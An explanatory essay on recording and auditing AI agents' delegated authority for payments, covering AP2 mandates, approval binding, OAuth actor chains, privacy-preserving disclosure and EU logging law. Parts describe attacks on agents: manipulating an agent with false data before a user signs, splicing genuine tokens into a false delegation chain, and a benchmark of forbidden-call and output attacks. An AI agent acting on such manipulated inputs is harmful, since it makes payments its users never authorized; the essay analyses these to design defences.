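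The conditions can be quite exact. In one of AP2's samples, the buyer wants one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. A checkout with both pairs of shoes and no socks fails. Eco, a vendor, lists payment conditions on the budget, payees, payment methods, amounts, dates and repeat purchases. A merchant that can't tell whether a condition is met can return an `unresolved_constraint` error, and the buyer then has to approve the finished purchase in person.

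A mandate's value as evidence depends on who signed it. AP2 allows the Trusted Surface to sign with a credential belonging to the buyer or with a key belonging to the *agent provider*, the company that supplies the agent. When the provider's key is used, the company is vouching that the buyer agreed. If the buyer later denies it, the merchant is relying on a statement from a company that may itself be at fault. The sample open mandate in AP2's documentation uses an agent provider's key.

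Even the buyer's signature doesn't prove that the agent described her wishes correctly. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond the Mandate* that valid signatures are not enough to show that a purchase reflects the buyer's intent if someone manipulated the agent before she signed. For example, false product data could lead the agent to draft a mandate for the wrong shoes, and once she signed it, the mandate would pass every check.

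AP2 also leaves delegation between agents out of scope, so Acme's finance agent has no specified way to pass a mandate to its subagent. Cumulative budgets are difficult too, because several merchants may need to know how much is left. EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for payment cards, published a draft framework for this in September 2026, with a comment period that ended on 30 September. It proposes shared "Intent Services" where companies could register what a consumer authorized and look up its current state. The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent* describes the related Mastercard design, which links identity, intent and action in one record that consumers, merchants and card issuers can consult in a dispute.

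### Binding approval to a described operation

AP2 covers purchases. *SUDP*, an April 2026 preprint by Yu, Geng and colleagues, proposes a Secret-Use Delegation Protocol for any operation that requires a password, API key or similar secret. A program called the *custodian* holds the secret, uses it only for an operation that someone has approved, and never gives it to the agent.

The approval covers a description with a fixed structure. For the €2,600 payment, it might contain:

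```
act     type: use
        target: Acme's payment key
        scope: pay EUR2600 to Norwood Supplies, invoice 2291
bind    redeemer: Acme's custodian
        recipient: none
valid   expiry: 10:30
        multiplicity: 1
```

The `redeemer` is the party that may act on the approval. A `recipient` is needed only if a secret is to leave the custodian. The `multiplicity` is the number of times the custodian may carry out the operation, and an unlimited value creates a standing approval. The approval then works as follows:

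1. The subagent proposes the description, *o*.
2. The custodian generates a random value, *r*, that works only once, and sends *o* and *r* to Ben's device.
3. The device displays *o*. If Ben approves, his authenticator signs β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)), where H is a hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and the label is a fixed text that identifies the protocol.
4. The custodian recalculates β from the description it received, verifies Ben's signature and makes the payment.

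If the subagent changed €2,600 to €3,600 after Ben's approval, H(o) would change and his signature would no longer match. The random value stops anyone from submitting the same signed approval twice.

This assumes that Ben's device displays the full description. It also assumes that the device and the custodian convert a description into exactly the same bytes, and that two different operations can't produce the same bytes. Yu and colleagues leave both to whoever builds the system. If the screen omitted the account number, Ben's signature would still be valid even though he never saw that number.

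The SUDP message that delivers Ben's approval also contains a key that helps unlock the custodian's stored secrets. Acme should log the description, the random value, the signature and the identifier of Ben's credential, but never that key. The record should also show that the credential belongs to a person, because Yu and colleagues allow another agent to act as the approver.

A login approval is much weaker evidence of what a person agreed to. Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay* describes a 1Password product that asks for biometric approval before it enters a saved password for Anthropic's Claude. According to the company, the model never sees the password and the access ends with the task. The approval covers the use of a credential, so a record of it wouldn't prove that Ben agreed to a particular payment.

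### Pausing a delegation to ask the user

The transfer to the subagent at 10:05 is also something that Alice might want to approve. Liu and colleagues let the authorization server pause a token exchange for this purpose:

1. The finance agent asks the server for a token for the subagent.
2. The server returns an `interaction_required` error with a web address, a minimum polling interval and an expiry time.
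3. The finance agent opens the address in Alice's browser. The page identifies the subagent and shows the scope and policy, a summary of the operation, and whether the authority will cross into another organization's systems.
4. Alice approves or refuses.
5. The finance agent repeats its request. It receives `interaction_pending` until she has decided, and a token if she approved and the other checks succeed.

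The draft recommends asking the user when an agent is new to them, when authority crosses between organizations, and when an operation is high-risk, such as a financial transaction. The server may skip the question if a standing authorization from the user already covers the case, but it should then log that decision.

The delegation record has no field for Alice's answer. `root_evidence_ref` points to her original grant, so the record could look the same whether she approved this transfer or the server never asked her. Acme's server should store the answer separately.

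A server could also refuse a token because the person took too long to approve. The draft recommends rejecting requests whose timestamp is more than five minutes off. If a server applied that limit to the time of the original proposal, it would refuse the token if Alice took seven minutes to approve.

### Ben's approval record

AP2 and SUDP preserve the content of an approval, but Acme needs a record that also covers changes, refusals and silence. Ben's could look like this:

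```json
{
  "event_id": "int-002",
  "trace_id": "acme-1001",
  "parent_id": "del-001",
  "proposed_step": {
    "by": "acme-payment-subagent",
    "action": "pay",
    "amount": "EUR 2600.00",
    "payee": "Norwood Supplies",
    "payee_account": "ending 4471",
    "reference": "invoice 2291"
  },
  "shown": {
    "screen": "payment-approval, version 7",
    "stored_copy": "screen-88213",
    "sha256": "..."
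  },
  "decision": "approved",
  "change": null,
  "decided_at": "2026-10-01T10:12:00Z",
  "approver": {
    "id": "ben@acme",
    "authenticated_with": "passkey and fingerprint",
    "authority": "acme-authority-022, version 3"
  },
  "covers": {
    "operation_hash": "...",
    "uses": 1,
    "valid_until": "2026-10-01T10:30:00Z"
  }
}
```

The proposed step and the screen need separate fields because the screen may have left something out. Even a stored copy of the screen doesn't establish that Ben read it. If Ben had reduced the payment to €2,400, `change` would contain the new amount and the hash would cover the changed version. The proposed step would stay at €2,600 so a reader could see what the agent had asked for.

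Ben's approval record can't identify the resulting payment because the bank hasn't made it yet. Instead, the bank's record points back to Ben's through its parent identifier, and the hash lets an auditor check that the payment matches what Ben approved. The limit of one use is meant to prevent a second payment if the bank's confirmation gets lost and the subagent tries again. The deadline matters because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, a delayed operation can still be pending after its approval stops being valid. For example, someone may withdraw the approval while the payment waits in a queue.

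Had things gone differently, the same fields might have contained the following:

| Field | Refusal | Override | Standing approval | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed step | Pay Norwood €2,600 | Pay Norwood €2,600 after the duplicate-invoice check blocked it | Pay Norwood up to €800 at a time | Pay Norwood €2,600 |
| What Ben was shown | The payment and a warning that the account is new | The payment, the block and the reason for it | The payee, limits and end date | Nothing; he never opened the request sent at 10:09 |
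| Decision | Refused | Block lifted | Approved in advance | None; Acme's rule for unanswered requests stopped the payment |
| Change | None | None | Limit cut to €500 at a time | None |
| Time | 10:12 | 10:12 | 10:12 | Deadline passed at 10:30 |
| Authentication | Passkey | Passkey, requested again for the override | Passkey | None |
| Action covered | None | This payment, once | Matching payments until 31 October, up to €2,000 in total | None |

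A refusal can easily go unrecorded because no payment follows for the bank to log. If Acme recorded only approvals, an agent could ask five times and be refused four times, and the record would show only the one approval.

An override replaces a decision that a person or program has already made. The record has to identify that decision, or the override will look like an ordinary approval. It should also include Ben's reason, since he may have good grounds for thinking the invoice is not a duplicate.

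Under a standing approval, each payment needs its own entry showing which approval the software relied on and how much of the total remained. The entry shouldn't list Ben as the approver of that payment, because he may have been on holiday when it went out.

When a request times out, nobody has made a decision, so the record should list Ben only as the person the system asked. It should also identify the rule Acme applied. If Acme's rule was to go ahead when nobody answers, the entry would have to show that the payment was made without approval.

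### Whether Ben can bind Acme

Even a perfect record of Ben's decision doesn't show that he had the authority to make it. A passkey can show that Ben's credential was used, but not that Acme let him approve €2,600. According to Biometric Update, the World Bank distinguishes three legal concepts. *Representation* is the legal ground on which one party acts for another. A *mandate* sets out the particular authority someone has received, a broader meaning than the word has in AP2. *Delegation* passes that authority to someone else, where the rules permit it.

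Ben may represent Acme because of his job. His mandate might cover supplier payments up to €10,000, and Acme's rules might forbid him to delegate it to a deputy or an agent. The World Bank's field for individual or joint action is also relevant, because if Acme requires two managers to approve payments above €2,000, Ben's approval of such a payment is valid but insufficient on its own.

Eichholtzer also rated how well existing infrastructure could answer the questions that a government service has to ask before it lets an agent act:

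| What the service must establish | Rating | In Ben's case |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the person who approves, through a national ID system | Strong | This is Ben |
| On whose behalf the agent acts | Partial | The agent acts for Acme |
| That a person may represent a company | Weak, often resting on administrative records alone | Ben may act for Acme |
| That a specific action is within the agent's authority | "To be built" | The subagent may pay Norwood €2,600 |

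These are one specialist's judgments about public services, not measurements. A bank may do better on the third because it keeps its own list of who can sign for each business account. But that list may not include a manager like Ben, who approves payments inside the company and never instructs the bank himself.

A service can check a person's authority by holding the authorization record itself, querying an official source, or accepting signed evidence that the person or agent presents. Finland's Suomi.fi e-Authorizations is an official source that an online service can query during a transaction to find out whether a user has the right to act for another person or a company. Signed evidence can work without a connection, and the EU is testing this method under its Digital Identity framework. Like an access token, though, signed evidence can remain usable after the authority behind it has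 ended.

An auditor needs to know what authority Ben had at 10:12, and he may have changed jobs by the time she looks it up. Ben's record therefore refers to a numbered version of his authority, and Acme has to keep that version for as long as it keeps the approval. If the bank relied on an outside register, it should save the dated reply it received.

Common rules for such checks are still at an early stage. In July 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, launched a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents. The group's planned work includes common definitions, reference architectures and ways for identity systems to work together, according to IT-Online's *New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity* (2026). The group can't issue binding standards and will pass its results to bodies that can. It scheduled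 its first in-person meeting for 30 November and 1 December in Paris. Eichholtzer urged governments, in the meantime, to decide who issues and revokes authority, and to pilot one transaction from the grant of authority to its withdrawal.

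## The case for recording and disclosing less

Ben's approval record contains his name, how he signed in, a copy of his screen and a reference to the limits of his authority. All of this is for an investigator who will probably never need it. At 10:13, the bank needed to know only that Acme had authorized a payment of this size from this account. A signature from Acme's server could have established that without naming Alice, Ben or the finance agent.

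Flanagan argued in December 2026, after the IETF's San Francisco meeting, that showing an agent has authority to do something doesn't necessarily require identifying the person who gave it. People may want to identify agents to work out who is liable, offer agents a better service, keep out malicious requests, or protect a business that relies on showing visitors advertisements. Each purpose requires different information, and some require no identity at all. A hotel that wants to give agents a faster booking page only has to know that the visitor is software.

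This is a better argument against disclosing names than against recording them. If Acme keeps Ben's name but doesn't send it to the bank, an investigator can still ask for it, but if Acme deletes the name, nobody may find out who approved the payment. Keeping too few records can also hurt privacy. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe an assistant that sends a user's address to a delivery company. Without a record of what the assistant shared and with whom, the user would struggle to discover that the address had also gone somewhere else.

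### What a full chain gives away

Web tracking shows which pages a person visited. An agent's instructions can also show what she was trying to do, under what constraints, and which decisions she was willing to delegate. In Flanagan's example, someone asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a set amount, and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. The airline needs the dates and perhaps the medical requirement. Nobody in the transaction needs the whole instruction, but a delegation chain that carried it to every service would disclose her medical condition, budget and job search to all of them.

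At Acme, the delegation chain mostly exposes working arrangements. The bank could learn from a few weeks of full records which clerk handles which suppliers, who approves her payments, when they both work, and which company supplies the subagent. Anyone who stole the bank's log would know whom to impersonate in an email to Alice.

Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that even a bare trace identifier shows that a larger task exists and roughly how big it is, while the parent identifiers show how the agents divided the work. Data from existing tracing systems is already routinely used for profiling accounts and for attackers' reconnaissance.

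Liu and colleagues recommend including their delegation chain, with any policies and task summaries in it, in the grant that passes from one company's server to another's. The bank could then receive Acme's internal spending rules along with the payment.

### Ways to withhold a name and still recover it

The simplest technique is to use a different identifier for each service. Acme could call Alice `p-7f3a` at the bank and `p-c21e` at a courier company, computing each from a secret key, her work address and the name of the service. The bank can tell that two payments came from the same clerk, but it can't match its records with the courier's. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest doing the same with the trace identifier where services don't need to join their records. An auditor who needs to join them must then get the matching identifiers from Acme.

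An *opaque reference* replaces the whole chain at the company's boundary. Acme's server removes the agents' names and sends `ref-93c1`, which only Acme's audit store can look up. This also hides how many agents took part. However, the same draft also aims to let an auditing service on either side of a boundary understand a transfer without access to the other side's systems, and an auditor who has only `ref-93c1` can't do that.

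A hash can stand in for content such as a prompt or an invoice. Kühlewind and Birkholz want later specifications to allow this for records in a transparency log, because more people may be able to read the log than took part in the conversation. Acme would register only the hash and keep the text itself. But a plain hash of something short is easy to reverse by guessing. Anyone with Acme's staff list can hash every name on it and see which result matches. Acme can prevent this by adding a secret random value, called a *salt*, before hashing:

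```
H("ben@acme")                   anyone with a staff list can match this
H("9f2c81d0..." ‖ "ben@acme")   only someone with the salt can
```

Even then, the log's receipt reveals that some interaction took place around that time.

If Acme encrypts Ben's name with a named auditor's public key and sends the result with the payment, the bank can store the name without being able to read it. Unlike with an opaque reference, the auditor can still recover the name if Acme loses its records or refuses to cooperate. But the bank can't check the encrypted name, so if Acme encrypts the wrong one, nobody will notice until the auditor decrypts it. The auditor should therefore decrypt a sample of records from time to time. The auditor must also keep the private key for as long as the records are kept, and anyone who steals it can read them all.

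*Selective disclosure* lets a recipient verify part of a signed token without seeing the rest. The standard format for it, SD-JWT (RFC 9901), works as follows:

1. Acme's server takes each claim that it may want to hide and hashes the claim's name and value with a fresh salt.
2. It puts the hashes in the token in place of the claims, and signs the token.
3. It gives the subagent the token and, separately, the salts and values.
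4. The subagent sends the bank the token, with only those salts and values that the bank needs.
5. The bank hashes what it received and checks that the results appear in the signed token.

The bank's copy keeps the hashes of the hidden claims. If a dispute arises a year later, Acme can release the salt and value for Alice's name, and the bank can confirm that they match what Acme originally signed. The weakness is that the token's holder chooses what to reveal in step 4, and here the holder is the subagent, whose conduct may be under investigation.

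### Six profiles for the actor chain

Prasad and colleagues give the choice to the authorization server instead. Revision 01 of their draft, dated 15 June 2026, defines three levels of disclosure:

| Disclosure | Actors named in the token | The draft's example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everyone who has acted so far | An emergency software fix, where the deployment service must see that the incident commander and a security approver both signed off |
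| Subset | Those the server selects for this recipient, or nobody | A merger review whose contributors may not be allowed to know about one another |
| Actor-only | The current actor | A bank's wire-payment pipeline, where the fraud check needs to know only that sanctions screening called it |

Each level has two forms, making six profiles. In the *declared* form, recipients trust the server's account of the chain. In the *verified* form, each agent also signs a proof of its own step, and the token carries an `actc` claim containing a value computed from that proof and the previous step's value. The bank can't read any names in `actc`, but if Acme later produces the agents' proofs, an auditor can check that they match the value in the bank's log.

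None of the three levels hides Alice, who is the token's subject. The server separately decides whether to identify her by her ordinary name, by an identifier specific to the recipient, or by an alias that lasts for one task. (Acme's server would also need its own way of knowing that Alice set the task, because the declared profiles start from the client credentials grant, which doesn't identify her.)

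Suppose that Acme's server uses the alias `p-7f3a` for Alice. The parties then see the following:

| | Full | Subset | Actor-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | The alias, the finance agent and the subagent | The alias, and one, both or neither of the agents | The alias and the subagent |
| Acme's authorization server | Alice and both agents | Alice and both agents, and which of them it showed the bank | Alice and both agents |
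| An outside auditor with the bank's log | The same as the bank | The same as the bank | The same as the bank |
| An outside auditor with Acme's records too | Alice and both agents | Alice and both agents, and which of them the bank saw | Alice and both agents |

Ben doesn't appear anywhere because his approval wasn't a hop. The approvers in the draft's emergency fix are links in the chain, so Acme could include Ben by routing payments through his approval system.

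The subset profiles can mislead anyone who reads the bank's log in the usual way. The outermost `act` normally names the current actor, but under subset disclosure the server may reveal an earlier actor and hide the current one. If Acme decided not to disclose its supplier's subagent, the bank might log:

```
Subset disclosure, finance agent only
10:13 subject=p-7f3a actor=acme-finance-agent
      profile=verified-subset
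      action=pay amount=EUR2600 result=ok

Actor-only disclosure
10:13 subject=p-7f3a actor=acme-payment-subagent
      profile=verified-actor-only
      action=pay amount=EUR2600 result=ok
```

In the subset entry, the bank has recorded the wrong actor, although the token was valid. The token's `actp` claim identifies its profile, and the bank needs to log and understand that claim. Actor-only disclosure is safer for a payment like this one because it always names the acting party.

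A task can't change its profile once it has started. If Acme wants to disclose the whole chain to its internal ledger but only the subagent to the bank, it has to use a subset profile for both and make sure its server always includes the current actor.

The merger example also shows a limit of the draft. Whoever requests a token can read it before passing it on, so the server must leave out anyone the requester isn't allowed to know about. The antitrust counsel requests the chief executive's token, so it can't name contributors who must be hidden from the counsel, even though the executive may need to see them. Prasad and colleagues leave for future work a form of encryption that would solve this. They allow SD-JWT as an extra layer, but only to present the same names that the token already discloses.

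Less disclosure also weakens the signatures, because an agent signs only for the actors it can see. If agents A, B and C act in turn under the verified actor-only profile, the proofs cover A, then A and B, then B and C, and an auditor can match the overlaps. Under a subset profile, the server may hide each agent's caller, which leaves the auditor no overlaps to match. The draft accepts that the signatures don't protect the hidden part of a chain against a dishonest server.

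Under the profiles, every token in a task carries the same random identifier, `acti`, so two services that compare logs can still tell that they worked on the same task.

### Services that can't tell customers apart

Many website operators, by contrast, complain that agents already disclose too little. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that prevent a site from seeing the user. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* recounts Cloudflare's example of a personal assistant called Ezra who runs errands for four clients. If a client disputes a purchase, the store can't prove which of the four authorized it. If a bank notices that one client is guessing passwords, it can only ban Ezra, which also locks out the other three.

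This is a serious objection to hiding the principal completely, but the bank can block one client out of four without knowing the client's name, as long as it has a stable way to tell the four apart. Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, an identity company, propose graduated levels of identification that don't require every user to disclose who they are. According to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026), a "Hashed User ID" would let a site act against one account behind a shared agent. Each site should receive a different ID for the same user, because a single ID shared by every site would be a new way to track people across the web.

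The complaint also applies to aliases that last for only one task. If Alice got a new alias for each task, the bank couldn't see that the same clerk had authorized ten disputed payments.

### Laws that require a name

The EU's AI Act requires logs for *high-risk* systems, a category that covers certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and safety components of certain products. Four of its articles are relevant here:

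| Article | What it requires | Must a log identify people? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime | Only for remote biometric identification |
| 14 | People can oversee the system, override its output and stop it | No, although two people must check a biometric match |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | No |
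| 26 | The organization using the system assigns oversight to competent people and keeps its logs for at least six months | No, although it has to know whom it assigned |

For remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a watchlist, Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires the log to show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. Under Article 14, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for police, migration, border and asylum work.

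That is the only place in these four articles where a log has to identify a reviewer. Paying supplier invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so none of these duties would apply to Acme's finance agent. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, also postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

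Some older rules are stricter. In the United States, 21 CFR 11.50 covers signed electronic records that drug and medical device makers keep for the Food and Drug Administration. Each record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. The name must appear whenever someone displays or prints the record, so an alias alone is not enough. If an agent drafted the production record for a batch of medicine, the record would have to name the employee who signed to approve it.

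Kühlewind and Birkholz say that SOX, a US law on company accounts, and PSD2, the EU's payment services directive, require transactions to be attributable, authorized and auditable. They don't cite a provision that requires the name of each approver.

### Limits on keeping employees' approvals

The GDPR lets Acme record Ben's name if it has a good enough reason. Article 5 limits personal data to what a stated purpose requires, and limits how long an organization may keep the data in a form that identifies someone. Settling payment disputes is a good reason to record who approved a payment. Measuring how many invoices Ben clears each morning is a different purpose, which Acme would have to justify separately. Acme couldn't easily rely on Ben's consent, because regulators doubt that employees are free to refuse their employer.

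The EU's Court of Justice decided a similar case in 2023 (C-579/21). A customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S, who had also worked there, wanted to know which employees had looked at his data, when, and why. The court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes, but generally not to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions. He could get the names only if he needed them to exercise his own rights effectively, and even then the employees' rights had to be taken into account. A bank can therefore be justified in withholding names that it was right to log.

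Article 5 sets no fixed retention period, so Acme has to choose one for each kind of data. Accounting law may require a period of years for evidence of who approved a payment. Acme could delete the stored copy of Ben's screen and the details of his sign-in once the time for disputing the payment has passed, because they lose most of their value then.

Deletion is harder in a transparency log because nobody can remove an entry, so if Acme logs Ben's name, it stays there. Acme can instead log a salted hash and later delete the salt and the original record, after which nobody can practically connect the hash to Ben.

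An alias doesn't take a record outside the GDPR, because the data is still personal for anyone who can link it to Alice, as Acme can. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that such data may not be personal for a recipient with no reasonable means of making that link (C-413/23 P). The bank probably shouldn't rely on this ruling, since it would expect Acme to identify the person behind `p-7f3a` in any serious dispute.

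### Who can turn the alias back into Alice

Limiting disclosure can usually satisfy both sets of rules. The drug maker must name the approver in its own record, and the face-matching system's log must identify the people who checked a match, but neither rule requires sending those names to other companies.

Banks are an exception, because EU anti-money-laundering rules require them to identify anyone who claims to act for a customer. They usually do this when a company registers the people who can operate its account. If Alice isn't one of them, the bank may insist that a registered person take responsibility for the agent's payments. Restricted disclosure also fails when the recipient's decision depends on the hidden part of the chain. For example, a bank can't refuse every payment that came through a hijacked finance agent if it sees only the subagent.

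In the other cases, an investigator depends on whoever holds the *mapping*, the list that connects aliases to people. Acme is the obvious holder because it already knows its own staff, so nobody new learns their names. But Acme is also a party to any dispute with the bank, and it might lose the list or blame an employee who has since left. A salted hash in the bank's log would prevent Acme from substituting another name later, but not from claiming that it had lost the salt. A copy of the mapping encrypted to an outside auditor would still let the investigator identify the person, but it would require trusting the auditor with the names.

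Consumers face a harder choice. If Alice uses an assistant at home, the company that supplies it may hold the mapping for every shop, clinic and employer it contacts for her. Each service learns less about her, but the company can see the whole pattern, so the correlation that worries Flanagan is still possible. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own design. It hides nothing from the server that issues the tokens, and other parties can recover much of what it hides from them by pooling their logs. For sensitive work, an independent holder that stored only the mapping and never saw the tasks would be a better choice.

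Acme could reasonably send the bank a stable alias, the subagent's name and a salted hash of the full record with each payment, and keep the real names in its own records. For payments large enough to end up in court, it could add a copy of the full record, encrypted to an auditor both companies accept.

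## Does a recorded chain prove that the delegation happened?

A salted hash in the bank's log stops Acme from rewriting its full record after the payment, but it doesn't show that the record was true in the first place. If the record states that Alice gave authority to the finance agent, which passed part of it to the subagent, an auditor who wants to rely on that needs to know who vouched for each transfer of authority and what they had checked.

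### What a valid chain must satisfy

Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, an April preprint about agents in US federal agencies, gives unusually exact conditions. Each transfer produces a token that names a giver (`src`) and a recipient (`dst`) and contains a hash of the token before it. A sequence of tokens τ₀, τ₁, … τₙ is a valid chain if:

- τ₀.src is a person;
- τᵢ.dst = τᵢ₊₁.src for every i, so that each recipient is the next giver;
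- τᵢ.parent = H(τᵢ₋₁) for every i above 0, where H is the hash function.

Alice's morning satisfies all three:

```
token 0   src: Alice           dst: finance agent   parent: none
token 1   src: finance agent   dst: subagent        parent: H(token 0)
```

If a hop is missing from the middle of the chain, the recipient of one grant won't match the giver of the next. But suppose Alice had made a similar grant the day before, with a limit of €500. Both grants have the same giver and recipient, so the names don't show which one the subagent's authority came from, but the hash in token 1 matches only one of them. OAuth's nested `act` claim lists the actors but has no equivalent of this hash.

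These conditions only test whether the records fit together. Anyone able to sign tokens could write "Alice" in the first one, calculate the hashes correctly and produce a valid chain for a delegation that never happened. In Patil's system, only the Delegation Authority Service (DAS) can sign, and it is ordinary software with no language model making the decisions. Alice submits a request in plain words, and the DAS creates the first token. Because she signs nothing, the auditor must rely on the DAS alone for evidence that she started the chain. The DAS also derives the token's scope from her role, so the scope may be wider than she meant to allow.

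### SentinelAgent's properties and tests

The DAS enforces seven properties:

| Property | Requirement | In Acme's case |
|---|---|---|
| P1, narrowing | Each scope lies within the one before it | The subagent can pay but can't read invoices |
| P2, intent | Each subtask fits the user's original request | "Pay supplier invoices" fits what Alice asked for |
| P3, policy | Rules attached to the first token apply at every later hop | The subagent inherits Acme's payment rules |
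| P4, reconstruction | The DAS can follow the hashes from any action back to a person | From the payment to Alice |
| P5, containment | Only a limited number of actions can follow a detected violation | None, because each payment needs the DAS's permission |
| P6, calls | An agent makes only the software calls its token lists | The subagent can call the bank's payment interface |
| P7, outputs | An agent returns only the types of output its token lists | It may return a receipt but not a customer profile |

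P5 would have stopped the €1,000 payment at 10:22 if Alice's revocation had reached the DAS by then, but it requires a call to the DAS before every payment.

All the properties except P2 are fixed rules. Patil used a model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach, and found no violation of the six rules in 2,744,789 states. This result is good evidence that the rules are consistent with the design. The check doesn't test the code, and Patil says the guarantees depend on a correct implementation.

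Patil also built a benchmark of 516 scenarios, of which 150 are attacks and 366 are legitimate work. The original version of the intent check, P2, was the weakest of the three checks tested, along with P7:

| Checks in use | Attacks stopped, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| P2 alone | 20 |
| P7 alone | 20 |
| P6 alone | 130 |
| P6 and P7 | 150 |
| P2, P6 and P7 | 150 |

None of these setups blocked any legitimate work. P2 added nothing to the total, though it can stop an attack earlier, before the agent receives a token. Patil reports 88.3% for a version of P2 with a retrained model. That figure can't come from this benchmark's 150 attacks, because 88.3% of 150 is not a whole number. It matches the average from a separate test on the 190 examples used for retraining.

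The perfect score is limited evidence because, as Patil acknowledges, the same person designed the attacks and the defense, and built each attack category so that P2, P6 or P7 could catch it. In further trials, the defense stopped all 30 attacks by a simulated outsider and all 45 by what Patil calls an independent red team, but these trials also mostly tested forbidden calls and outputs.

More importantly for an auditor, no category in the benchmark contains a forged chain. The agents make forbidden calls, return forbidden outputs or reuse expired tokens, all under delegations that the DAS actually issued. Patil separately constructed one attack that alters a token's hash, and P4 catches it, but that is tampering by someone without the signing key. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a false chain would pass.

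Someone with the signing key could make a false delegation pass verification. Patil calls the DAS a single point of trust and accepts that every guarantee fails if an intruder takes it over. The proposed remedy is to run three copies and require signatures from two. In a simulation, all 50 tokens still verified when one copy crashed, and again when one copy produced corrupt signatures. Requiring two signatures should also force an intruder to take over two copies, but the simulation didn't include a copy that signed a false delegation.

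The prototype also signs tokens with HMAC, the keyed hash used in Macaroons, so anyone with the key to check a token can also forge one. An outside auditor would have to rely on the DAS to verify its own records or hold a key that could have produced them. Public-key signatures would fix this without changing much else.

### Two genuine tokens and a false chain

With OAuth, creating a false chain may not require breaking into the server. Chiradeep Chhaya (2026) calls this *chain splicing* and described it to the IETF's OAuth working group in an analysis dated 26 February 2026, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*.

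In a token exchange, the authorization server validates the principal's token and, if there is one, the actor's. RFC 8693 doesn't require the server to check that the two tokens belong to the same delegation, so a server that follows the standard could combine them into a chain that nobody authorized.

Suppose that Acme also has a payroll agent, which works only for Ben. After such a mistake, the bank's log might contain this line:

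```
10:13 subject=alice@acme actor=acme-payroll-agent
      via=acme-finance-agent scope=payments
      action=pay amount=EUR2600 result=ok
```

Every name is real and the server's signature is valid, but nobody allowed the payroll agent to act for Alice. An investigator would also need other records to determine what went wrong. If an attacker controlled the finance agent and used it to bring in the payroll agent, the line accurately records a transfer that Acme had forbidden. If someone else was using the payroll agent's credential, the line names an agent that did nothing.

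Chhaya's analysis gives a hypothetical hospital example in which an agent that writes radiology reports appears to be working for a cancer specialist, and so might get access to her patients' notes. Chhaya argues from the text of the specification and reports no incident or product test. Two AI systems, Claude and Gemini, helped prepare the analysis. Chhaya counts their checking as independent validation, which seems generous because they also helped with the research.

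The argument about the missing check still looks right to the extent that the standard leaves the decision to each server's policy. The analysis's "critical" severity rating is harder to assess because it depends on an attacker controlling an agent that takes part in several delegations, the server not making the extra check, and someone relying on the resulting history.

One day earlier, Prasad, Krishnan and two colleagues (2026), who also wrote the six disclosure profiles, had described a closely related gap in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chain for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. They objected that the standard treats earlier actors as informational and so provides no cryptographic proof of the path. They proposed replacing nested `act` claims with a tamper-evident list, whereas their June draft keeps the nested claims and adds evidence alongside them.

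### Whether the replies work for an audit

Under RFC 8693, services must ignore earlier actors when they decide whether to allow a request, so a false history shouldn't get anyone access if the bank follows that rule. The rule doesn't cover the log line above or the analysis's own example, where the wrong name belongs to the *current* actor, which the bank is supposed to consider.

The rule doesn't help an investigator, who reads the log mainly for its history. An unproven name is still a useful lead, but it isn't enough on its own to blame anyone. If the agents' own records no longer exist, the name may be her only evidence.

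Another reply is that everyone who uses OAuth already has to trust the authorization server. But in the analysis's example, the server works correctly and has received inputs that don't belong together. This seems to me to be the central disagreement, because trusting a server not to invent names is different from trusting it to know whether a transfer took place. The server's signature is evidence that it issued the token, but only its policy and a record that it applied the policy can show what it knew about the transfer. The problem is worse across several companies, where each server copies the history it received from the previous one and cannot check it.

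The `may_act` claim narrows the gap. At 10:05, the finance agent's token listed the payment subagent as eligible to act for Alice, so a server that enforced the claim would have refused the payroll agent. But `may_act` is optional, and it identifies the agent but not the task. If the payment subagent were working for Alice and Ben at the same time, the claim in Alice's token would identify the right agent but not whose job it was doing.

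Ayesha Dissanayaka, co-author of the expired draft on Alice's grant to her first agent, agreed with Chhaya about the gap but saw a practical difficulty, because an agent often discovers which subagents it needs only partway through a task. Listing every candidate in advance would make tokens very large and prevent a trusted substitute from replacing an agent that fails.

She was considering a check by the server before each new hop, combined with a token addressed to one intended actor. The server would refuse an exchange by anyone else. Chhaya thought this was the right approach but listed several ways for it to fail:

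- Some tokens have no addressee, or have several.
- A large service may run many copies of an agent under different names, so a simple comparison of names would reject legitimate requests.
- A refresh token might let an agent continue after Alice had revoked its authority, unless the server repeated the check at each renewal.

The approach also adds a call to the server at every hop, and an outage there would stop all delegation between agents.

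Chhaya's distinction between a check and a receipt is the more useful part of the exchange for someone reading the log a year later. A check can stop a false hop, but the token may look the same whether or not the server performed the check. A receipt is a signed statement that a particular server authorized one agent to delegate to another, at a stated time and with a stated scope. Chhaya would add the check first, which is sensible if the aim is to prevent fraud, but a company that expects disputes over payments should want both. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), another draft, proposes a linked series of signed receipts showing which issuer added each visible actor, so that a recipient doesn't have to rely only on the server that issued the final token.

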